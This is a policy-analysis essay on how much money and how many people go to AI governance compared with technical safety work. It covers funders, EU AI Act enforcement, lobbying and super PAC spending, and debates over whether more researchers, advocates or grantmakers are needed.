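Two of the larger funders on Manifund's list make governance a major part of their AI work. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lists only one AI programme, which is on governance. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, funds international cooperation in Asia, including China, and safety and governance capacity in Europe. Its grantees include the European team of the Institute for Law & AI.

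Manifund expects Macroscopic and Astralis to give a combined $200 million in 2026, or 11% of the total. That is too high an estimate of their governance funding. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its causes, which also include animal welfare and democracy. Astralis wrote in a job advertisement that it planned to "mobilize" about $100 million by the end of 2026, but its goal of $100 million in *grants* is for 2027. It gave out just over $30 million in its first 18 months.

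Other funders support governance without reporting how much they spend on it. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants restrictions on AI, including liability laws, speed limits and off-switches. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for independently supervised inspections between rival AI companies. The prize counts as governance funding under the definitions used here because it pays companies to change how they check one another.

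The list omits some governance funders. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants, of $300,000 and $150,000, for dialogues among scientists from different countries on how to reduce risks from AI. Both grants are small. The foundation files the second under democracy, rights and governance, where someone searching for AI safety grants might not look.

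Much larger amounts go to AI governance broadly defined. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*, a company blog post, describes a $500 million coalition of funders that pays for social, political and institutional responses to AI, not technical safety research. In Europe, 18 funding partners have pledged €10 million to "redirect AI", according to the European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. Most of this money probably isn't aimed at catastrophic risks, but counting all of it could make governance look well funded compared with technical safety.

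### Multi-year grants and political money

Funders often record a multi-year grant entirely in the year they approve it. Four of the 2025 grants in the table total $71 million, but they cover two or three years each and so fund only about $25 million of work a year. This can make a field's income seem to collapse the year after a large renewal, even though that grant is still paying its staff.

Grant conditions have a similar effect. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new research organisation Resolution explains that only $108 million is a base grant, while the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. Resolution will also pass some of the money on to other groups, so that portion could be listed twice.

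Legal limits on political spending affect governance work much more than technical work. Under US tax law, charities can't support or oppose candidates for office and can do only limited lobbying. A charity that opts for the fixed spending limits may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. A private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying generally has to pay a penalty tax.

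Donors who want to pay for lobbying or election campaigns therefore use other routes, such as political action committees or advocacy groups whose donors get no tax deduction. Much of that money is missing from lists of charitable grants. Technical safety research rarely needs those routes, so the lists make governance funding look smaller relative to technical safety funding than it is.

These restrictions can also put funders off. EA Funds closed its Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, and the outgoing managers cited institutional friction over certain grants, including "policy-adjacent work", as one reason. Coefficient donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

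### Would a small share mean that governance is short-changed?

If governance were shown to get a tenth of the money, part of the explanation would be that technical work costs more. Coefficient encourages technical groups to ask for bigger computing budgets and for higher salaries to compete for staff. Some of the people Coefficient itself tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies.

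As an invented example, suppose a technical researcher costs $600,000 a year, including computing power, and a policy researcher costs $200,000. With 100 people in each field, technical safety gets 75% of the money. A funder who wanted equal budgets would have to pay for three times as many policy researchers as technical ones. Which field looks neglected can therefore depend on whether one compares headcounts or budgets, and neither measure is wrong.

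Rising salaries also mean that funding can grow faster than the amount of work done. If a field's budget doubles because everyone's pay doubles, no extra research gets done, except perhaps by people who would otherwise have left.

Berger's letter partly supports the argument that a funder that gives less to governance must have found that governance work achieves less. Early in 2025, he writes, staff saw that more capable AI had made technical experiments more tractable, and that the main shortages were now money and talent instead of promising lines of research. That is a considered reason to spend more on technical work, but it doesn't show that governance had become less useful, and he doesn't report comparing the two.

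In another respect, the letter weakens the argument. Berger says Coefficient now needs to focus less on equalising marginal returns and more on ambitious goals. He writes that many of its best grants were far above its usual standard and became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or in effect started an organisation. If good opportunities arise this way, a small governance budget may mean only that nobody has yet built the organisations that could spend more. Coefficient also says that staff time limits it most, so some good governance projects may be unfunded because grantmakers lack time, not because Coefficient lacks money.

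### The comparison with $725 billion

People often show how neglected AI safety is by comparing its funding with what companies spend on AI. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about 390 times the philanthropic total for AI safety, and an even larger multiple of whatever part of that total goes to governance.

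These figures give a fair sense of scale, although they aren't closely comparable. Capital spending leaves out researchers' salaries but includes data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The philanthropic total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety and policy staff.

The ratio also fell between the two years, from about 720:1 to about 390:1, while the gap in dollars grew by more than $300 billion. People can therefore use the same data to argue either that safety is catching up or that it is falling further behind.

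Neither figure helps to estimate marginal impact, because the formula for it doesn't include what the companies plan to build. Similarly, a city spends far more on buildings than on fire inspectors, but you can't tell from that ratio whether it needs another inspector. That depends on how many buildings go uninspected and how often an inspection prevents a fire.

Spending on development can still matter indirectly. If it brings dangerous systems sooner, governance may become more urgent or have less time to work. The same applies to technical safety, so the $725 billion is no reason to prefer one field over the other. What companies spend on lobbying against new rules would be a more useful comparison for governance, because it directly counters the advocates' efforts.

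## Do government action and company lobbying change the assessment?

Governments and companies probably employ most of the people who work on rules for AI, and the headcounts above leave out most of these employees. A *narrow* count of AI governance includes only people focused on catastrophic risk, while a *broad* count adds regulators, standards bodies, academic lawyers and company policy teams. The field is small by the narrow count and fairly large by the broad one, but many people in the broad count work on problems other than catastrophic risk, and some oppose the rules that safety advocates want.

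### How much the boundary matters

More than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all US federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. McAleese's list has only 489 non-technical FTEs worldwide. Each row of the table below adds people to the row above it, and the last column applies the *S*/*R* formula with the same *S* throughout.

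| Who counts | People | Good done by an extra person, relative to the first row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McAleese's non-technical FTEs, without government bodies | 404 | 1 |
| Plus 25 non-technical FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute and about 35 EU officials who supervise the most powerful models | 464 | 0.87 |
| Plus the other 110 or so staff of the EU's AI Office | 574 | 0.70 |
| Plus the federal lobbyists | 4,074 | 0.10 |

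Adding a few regulators to the count of people working on AI governance barely changes how useful an extra person looks, but adding the 3,500 lobbyists makes that person look a tenth as useful. That estimate is far too pessimistic, partly because the 3,500 figure counts someone who spent one afternoon on AI the same as someone who spent all year on it. The source of the figure, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), also includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles. Only 30% of the lobbyists worked for software and services companies, and the rest represented industries such as health care, finance and defence.

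A fairer count would include only the share of each person's work that helps with the problem. Suppose (the figure is invented) that 5% of the lobbyists' time goes to supporting rules that would make a catastrophe less likely. That is equivalent to 175 full-time people, and adding them to the second row gives 639. An extra person then does 63% as much good as in the first row.

The people in the broad count also have more problems to deal with, such as copyright, deepfakes, discriminatory hiring software and electricity prices, so *S* has to grow along with *R*. Anyone comparing governance with technical safety would have to broaden the technical side too, by adding the many engineers who make commercial models more reliable. The broad count is good evidence that society has started to pay attention to AI rules. Truthout reports that OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found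 774 organisations with lobbyists working on AI in 2025. But the broad count is poor evidence that enough people are working on the worst risks.

### What governments added in 2026

The European Union added the most government action. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which power chatbots and AI agents, since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and fine companies. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the EU can bar companies that break the rules from the European market. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks such as biological attacks and loss of control over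 AI, so even a narrow count of AI governance work should include some of this enforcement. The EU has postponed separate duties for high-risk AI systems.

The EU's AI Office has a small staff for its job. It has about 145 employees, according to a Commission official cited in the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). An AI researcher estimated that about 35 of them supervise the most powerful models, and the report says this work will probably take more than 150 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the office's evaluation unit at 36 people.

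AP reported that the office was taking on 38 more people to monitor AI companies. The team has about half the people it probably needs if they come on top of the 35, or about a quarter if the two figures describe the same team. Hiring is slow, partly because EU salaries can't compete with those at AI companies, so a bigger budget wouldn't fix the shortage unless the pay scales also changed.

European Commission officials started using their investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in August, when they sent their first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th. One set asked developers about safety, security and independent evaluations. Another asked more than 30 companies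 about copyright and training data. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The same officials have to divide their time between copyright and catastrophic risk. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has urged the Commission not to put all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. The AI Office therefore adds at most 145 staff to the narrow count, and the actual number could rise or fall with the Commission's priorities.

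Outsiders may also achieve more now that the Commission has powers to enforce the AI Act. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups asked the Commission's leaders to use those powers "with confidence and resolve", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. One of the organisers thought the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, a good complaint or technical analysis sent to the Commission in those months could have an unusually large effect.

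Britain's AI Security Institute has 75 FTEs on McAleese's list, about twice as many as the 35 officials who supervise the most powerful models in Brussels, but unlike them it relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had fewer than 60 non-technical FTEs, since the list gave that total for the center and the EU AI Office combined.

Some American states have passed laws that impose duties on AI companies. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to meet new safety standards from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has an audit law, which should create work for auditors even if the state hires no inspectors. In both states, the effect will depend on how many competent people check what the companies do.

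Federal action has mostly produced promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to adopt internal controls, board oversight and external audits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. It may still increase demand for auditors, and advocates can now hold the companies to commitments they signed. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has gone further by sending OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy, which it can do with its existing powers and staff.

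Diplomacy has so far brought attention to AI governance but little else. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but a dialogue alone doesn't require developers to do anything. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have called for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026), but nobody has set one up yet.

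### What companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI spent nearly $3 million and Anthropic $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Both spent more than that in the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of the year, OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times. From July to September, OpenAI spent another $1.53 million and Anthropic another $2.11 million, while the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million.

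Those last three figures come from Infobae and add up to $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total for the same quarter at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since companies may use either the tax code's definition of lobbying or the lobbying law's. On either total, spending is rising fast from a low base.

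Estimates for the whole industry are much larger. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That is not far below the rough upper limit of $167 million for Coefficient Giving's governance grants that year. Issue One, a political reform group, found that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Issue One (2026) counted $41.8 million in the first half of 2026 for 11 companies and their trade associations. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These company totals include lobbying on every subject, so they overstate what the companies spent on AI.

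AI lobbying also shouldn't all be counted as opposition to regulation. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the company's subjects. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a disclosure names the subject of a meeting but not what the lobbyist asked for, and that spending doesn't show whether the lobbying worked. Some of the lobbying isn't about safety rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying for government support of their industry as much as against regulation.

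### Election money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not donate to candidates. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

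| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races not yet called |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, has a lower total of $79 million, but it covers only House and Senate races. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. (Its candidate won, then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.)

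Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His claim does not fit the election figures, since the network that wanted stricter rules probably spent more. His case is stronger for lobbying, although some companies that lobby favour more oversight.

Safety advocates' election spending is advocacy, so it belongs in a full count of governance resources, but it is easy to overcount. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News) reports that Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using Anthropic's donations for elections. And $63 million spent mostly on campaigns does not pay for staff who can draft an audit requirement.

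The success rates in the table are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates, including $21.3 million on one man.

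Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have helped defeat Bores without changing how the seat's holder will vote.

### Why opposing money can't simply be added to *R*

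An extra worker achieves less as *R* grows because others have taken the easy opportunities. A lobbyist trying to defeat an audit bill changes what its advocates can achieve without taking any of their opportunities. He may make an extra advocate more or less useful, depending on how strong the opposition is.

Suppose that a bill's chance of passing is equal to the advocates' share of all the effort on it. With *A* advocates and *O* opponents, all equally effective, the chance is

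*A*/(*A* + *O*)

The table shows what an eleventh advocate adds.

| Opponents | Chance with 10 advocates | Chance with 11 advocates | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| 90 | 10% | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| 990 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.1 |

If passing the bill would do 1,000 units of good, the extra advocate does about 24 units of good in the close contest and about 1 in the hopeless one. With no opponents she does nothing, because the bill passes anyway. (Real bills can also fail because nobody cares about them, so in practice indifference works like a few opponents.)

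If opponents were added to *R*, an increase from zero to ten opponents would double *R* from 10 to 20 and halve the estimated value of an extra advocate. In the model, the same increase raises the advocate's value from zero to its highest level in the table. Adding opponents to *R* gets the direction of the change right only when they already outnumber the advocates.

The model gives the two sides equal weight, but in the US it is easier to block a bill than to pass one. A federal bill has to pass both the House and the Senate, where it generally needs 60 of 100 votes, and avoid a presidential veto. If each opponent counts for as much as three advocates, ten advocates facing ten opponents have a 25% chance of success, and an eleventh advocate adds 1.8 percentage points. Roughly equal election spending therefore doesn't mean the two sides are equally likely to get what they want.

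The model also assumes that neither side reacts to the other. If the industry responds to the eleventh advocate by hiring an eleventh opponent, the chance stays at 50%. Such reactions do happen, as when Public First began within months of Leading the Future to counter it.

Opponents' spending can also backfire, by increasing the advocates' resources or reducing the opponents' own. Bores was far from the lead when Leading the Future first attacked him, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had boosted his campaign. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation.

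This complicates the comparison with technical safety, because opposition affects governance far more. Hardly anyone pays for advertisements against research on deceptive models. Opposition could make governance a better choice for a newcomer who can join a close fight over a particular bill, and a worse one for a newcomer who would join a campaign with no realistic chance. The answer depends much more on which campaign the newcomer joins than on how much the industry spends in total.

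### Where the 65% comes from

In its guide to working in the US government, 80,000 Hours cites a poll in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure matches one in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. The centre surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. In that survey, 26% said the government had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said it had done too little.

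A June poll of 2,585 people found less support for more regulation. The Center Square reports that 45% of the registered voters polled said there was too little regulation, 13% said too much and 23% said about the right amount. The other 19% chose none of the three, compared with about 1% in the Annenberg survey. Among those who chose one, 56% said too little, so undecided people account for roughly half the gap between the two surveys. Differences in wording and in who took part may explain the rest. The claim that far more Americans want more regulation than want less is safer than the exact figure of 65%.

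The Annenberg question also didn't cover what the regulation should be for. In the same survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, and 41% of people with jobs worried about losing work to AI. Someone can want more regulation for either reason without thinking about human extinction.

Public concern can make governance more tractable. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. But concern isn't part of *R*, because worried voters don't write rules or check whether companies follow them.

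How much this matters depends on the rule. Stan reports that in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Officials can enforce a ban on a building fairly easily because anyone can see whether it is going up. Enforcing a rule that a model must not deceive its testers requires people who can design the test and understand the result.

80,000 Hours cites the opioid epidemic as a warning. Voters supported federal action, and Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because illegally made fentanyl had become the main danger. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills now in Congress, about half of which aim to reduce harms. Someone will have to work out which of those bills would still help if the main danger from AI changed too.

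## Which kinds of governance work are scarcest?

Governance work is probably scarcest closest to government decisions, where people persuade officials to adopt rules and then make those rules function. The evidence for this is one unpublished count and the impressions of people who hire, fund or advise others in the field.

A total for the whole field can't show such shortages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 researchers and 100 advocates work on governance, and that research and advocacy each have an *S* of 500. By the *S*/*R* formula, an extra researcher does about 1.7 units of good and an extra advocate does 5. Someone who knew only the field's totals would expect 2.5 from either. The smaller group doesn't always need people more, though. If research accounted for three-quarters of the combined *S*, an extra person would do 2.5 units of good in either job.

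### Three or four researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. In 2025 he estimated how AI governance staff in the US were split between two kinds of work, for his seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He sorted people by job title, using relevant organisations' public websites and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists in the other. He classified managers by what their staff did, and support staff by what their organisation did.

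He found 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He was confident that the true ratio, by his method, was between three and four.

He left out government employees, because they aren't supposed to push for particular policies, and professors with no tie to a research institute, policy institute or advocacy group. He also left out technical researchers, most full-time students, people who recruit or raise money for the field, and anyone who would leave decisions about AI entirely to individual companies. Some of his other choices are easy to reverse:

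| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green-Lowe's estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With his own group's 10 staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff, all as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 64 researchers at GovAI and two other British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| With researchers' part-time advocacy, by his own rough adjustment | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |

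The last row covers researchers who also brief politicians. Green-Lowe assumed that all of them spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professionals. He thought part-timers get too little practice at their pitch and can't justify an office near the Capitol or an expensive directory of congressional staff. If they are half as effective, researchers would have to spend almost half their time on advocacy for the two sides to be equal.

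Green-Lowe had an interest in the result, because most of the field's institutional donors had turned his group down and he expected that all its staff would soon need other jobs. Some of his exclusions helped his case, but leaving out the British researchers weakened it by making advocates look less scarce.

A bigger problem is that Green-Lowe hasn't published the list, so readers can't correct it as they corrected McAleese's. He explained that some organisations want to keep a low profile and that a quarrel over names would distract from his argument, and he offered to share the list case by case with people he trusted. McAleese's list still lends some support to Green-Lowe's estimate, because McAleese labelled only 79 of the 489 non-technical FTEs he listed worldwide as advocacy, a slightly smaller share than Green-Lowe's.

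Both are counts of people, which may be the wrong measure. When a reader questioned his figure of 299 corporate lobbyists, Green-Lowe agreed that the number of lobbyists is a weak measure of influence and that total spending would be better. The same applies to his figure of 55.75 advocates. His count also predates the 2026 midterms, when supporters of AI safety spent tens of millions of dollars on campaigns, which a headcount wouldn't show.

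### Carpenters and surveyors

In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post of the series, Green-Lowe calls the 3.6-to-1 ratio of research to advocacy backwards because advocacy is the central activity and research supports it. He argues that companies have bad incentives, and that changing those incentives takes political effort more than further understanding.

He compares the field to a building site, where a supporting worker becomes more valuable as the number of people he supports grows. A crew of 1,000 should have a full-time surveyor, because better planning helps all the carpenters. But if two friends have a year to build as many houses as they can, neither should spend it surveying.

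Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Let *A* be the number of advocates and *R* the number of researchers, and suppose each researcher makes every advocate 2% more effective:

total effect = *A* × (1 + 0.02*R*)

With 60 advocates and 200 researchers, the model gives a total of 300. One more advocate adds 5, while one more researcher adds 1.2. The best split of the same 260 people is 155 advocates and 105 researchers, which raises the total to about 480. If researchers were more useful, the best split would be closer to even, but in this model it would always include more advocates than researchers.

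Green-Lowe adds that most governance research is several steps away from any decision. A regulator who enforces an audit requirement, for example, affects companies directly. An advocate who finds a sponsor for the audit bill is one step removed, and the lawyer who drafts it is two. Someone who writes a commentary on the draft is three steps away, and someone who writes a general paper on types of audit is at least four. The paper has an effect only if other people complete every step in between. Green-Lowe would put perhaps 10% or 20% of the field into drafting, and he doubts that a field with about 60 advocates needs anybody writing commentary full-time.

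The model assumes that the hundredth advocate adds as much as the first. Green-Lowe accepts that this stops being true once a field is saturated, and Congress has a limited number of offices. If the advocates' combined effect grew with the square root of their number instead, the best split would be about 103 advocates and 157 researchers. Researchers should then outnumber advocates, but 60 advocates would still be too few. For 60 advocates and 200 researchers to be the best split, doubling the number of advocates would have to increase their combined effect by only about 18%.

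Green-Lowe's experience suggests saturation was a long way off. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. The head of a French think tank reports something similar from international institutions. Colleagues would say an institution was "already covered", which could mean that one person had given one talk there in 2023. These are anecdotes from people who want more advocacy, but telling lawmakers about a problem they have never heard of is at least an easy opportunity.

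A more serious problem for the argument is that research can be reused. A surveyor's plan helps only the crew on that site, but officials in Brussels can use American research, and so can a government that takes office in ten years. In the first model, an extra researcher does as much good as an extra advocate if the research helps 190 other people as much as it helps the 60 American advocates. That number is plausible, since the EU's AI Office alone has about 145 staff.

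But people have to use the research. Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers have worked on but nobody has taken to a decision-maker. One reader replied that proposals *should* outnumber drafts, because a few policies are worth far more than the rest and some promising ones turn out to be impractical or harmful. That is a good defence of papers that reject bad ideas, but a poor one of papers that list considerations and leave the choice to someone else.

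Advocacy for a badly designed rule may also achieve little. Green-Lowe himself describes the value of the field's efforts as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If advocates win an audit law that every model would pass, the quality is close to zero, and doubling the number of advocates adds little value. He thinks the ideas are already good enough. The rules he favours would make a company check with at least one other party, such as an insurer or an auditor, before it deploys a billion-dollar model. The field seems readier to demand such a check than to specify what the auditor should test.

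Even if the field has too many researchers, they may not make good advocates. In a comment on the same post, one reader argued that few people have the talent for both AI research and political persuasion. That reader had technical researchers in mind, but many policy researchers don't fit Green-Lowe's description of a good advocate either. He describes an extrovert who enjoys meeting strangers and reads them quickly. Green-Lowe would accept six months of retraining for a surveyor who becomes a carpenter, which makes sense if that person would end up a decent carpenter. But his ratio is a better guide to whom a funder should hire next than to which researchers should quit.

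### Making rules work

By Green-Lowe's reasoning, legislators, regulators, judges, prosecutors, and the auditors and insurers whom a law relies on are even more central than advocates, because they change companies' incentives directly. He thought almost none of this work was happening in 2025, because so few laws required anything of AI developers. That has begun to change, and the shortage of people is now easier to see. The EU's AI Office, for example, has at most about half the people it probably needs to supervise the most powerful models.

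There is no similar figure for the United States. 80,000 Hours describes the work there as getting the details right, handling disputes between agencies and drafting language that holds up. People in fairly junior posts can make a big difference, because decision-makers often defer to congressional staff and agency employees.

Money alone won't fill these posts, because most federal roles require American citizenship and some need a security clearance that takes many months. A political appointee almost always has to belong to the president's party, so a donation to the wrong candidate can rule someone out for years. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job to gain influence on AI policy, since promotion to a senior one usually takes a long time. A graduate may therefore not help relieve the shortage of experienced officials until well into the 2030s.

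State governments may offer a quicker way into AI governance work than the federal government. According to 80,000 Hours, they move much faster, their jobs are less competitive and the field is "less saturated". Its guide particularly recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. The guide doesn't count the people working in the field, so this is an informed impression, though a believable one.

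Congress could override state laws, which weakens the case for state work. Suppose an extra person in a state capital does three times as much good as one in Washington, DC for as long as the state's law survives. The state job is then the better choice unless the chance of an override is above two-thirds. This calculation slightly undervalues state work, because a law that Congress later overrides can still influence the national debate.

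### Projects that nobody has started

Some shortages are of whole organisations. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, wrote in 2026 that the field needed dozens of new projects. He named a few:

- a highly credible scorecard that rates AI companies
- technology for checking whether the parties to an AI agreement are keeping it
- better ways to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and advocacy for their use
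- more outside auditors who specialise in particular problems

Several of these mix governance with technical work, so a count that sorts people into two groups would miss them.

A project listed as missing may already exist in some form. SaferAI, for example, already rates how well companies manage risk, and gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%. Muehlhauser presumably wants a more influential scorecard. Coefficient's staff are well placed to spot gaps because, as the field's largest funder, it sees many proposals and can tell which kinds of project nobody proposes. But groups also shape their plans to suit Coefficient, and a project that its staff haven't thought of may be missing from both the field and the list.

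Coefficient now tries to fill such gaps itself by recruiting founders. This takes much more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Muehlhauser says Coefficient had to close its open call for proposals to make the change. Coefficient may now be less likely to consider good ideas that it isn't looking for.

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient argues that there is a shortage of people working on capacity-building, which means finding and training people for the field. She thinks many of the next people to join organisations such as GovAI, RAND and METR would have more impact if they founded or joined a capacity-building group instead. Her evidence includes surveys by her own team, which suggest that earlier capacity-building had large effects on people now in the field.

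Her advice can be reconciled with Green-Lowe's, even though a trainer is further from government decisions than most researchers are, because both rely on one person multiplying the effect of others' work. A trainer who brings in five good advocates does more for advocacy than she could by becoming an advocate herself, but Green-Lowe's complaint applies to her too if she brings in five more people who write general papers.

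### Who decides where the money goes?

Muehlhauser wrote about the missing projects while recruiting grantmakers, the people who find projects and decide whether to fund them. He said dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but only a tiny number of people could advise them on where to give it. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

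A reader who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He said he could name five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could each use another $10 million. Finding them would take very little searching, and the $50 million total is about what a new grantmaker might give out in a year. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to give out millions using common sense. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

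Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient. It may have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess everyone every few months. It may be waiting in the queue. Or it might have good uses for more money, but not good enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He also said that new staff would spend much of their time on strategy and on recruiting founders.

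The queue and the infrequent reassessments support Muehlhauser's case for hiring grantmakers. But if Coefficient holds money back because a project falls below its standard, another grantmaker will help only by finding a better project. He declined to discuss particular groups, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay comes from each cause. He is probably right that grantmakers are scarce, but "the money would sit in an account" partly because of the standard Coefficient has chosen.

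They also disagreed about what kind of person is in short supply. The reader recalled that one of Muehlhauser's colleagues had asked for relatively senior people, with perhaps six years' experience. Muehlhauser said he had hired several people around the time they finished their studies, and they had directed a lot of funding within 18 months. But Coefficient can hire only so many beginners before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them.

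Green-Lowe thinks the field lacks grantmakers with experience in politics and mainstream philanthropy, and he wants the main funders to hire some. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argues that most of these funders' staff are academic researchers, and that this is partly why they put too little into advocacy. His own rejection as an applicant may color his view, but someone at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) conceded part of the point. This person wrote that the funder was keen on advocacy but had taken a while to find staff who could learn enough about the opportunities to begin funding them.

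### Rich in money, short of people

A field can therefore have plenty of money and still be unable to get much more done. In that case, a neglectedness score calculated in dollars is misleading. To take another invented example, suppose a field has 200 experienced people available and each costs $250,000 a year to employ.

| | Short of money | Short of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual budget | $40 million | $150 million |
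| Experienced people available | 200 | 200 |
| Experienced people at work | 160 | 200 |
| Neglectedness in dollars, relative to the first column | 1 | 0.27 |
| What another $250,000 adds | One more person at work | Nothing |
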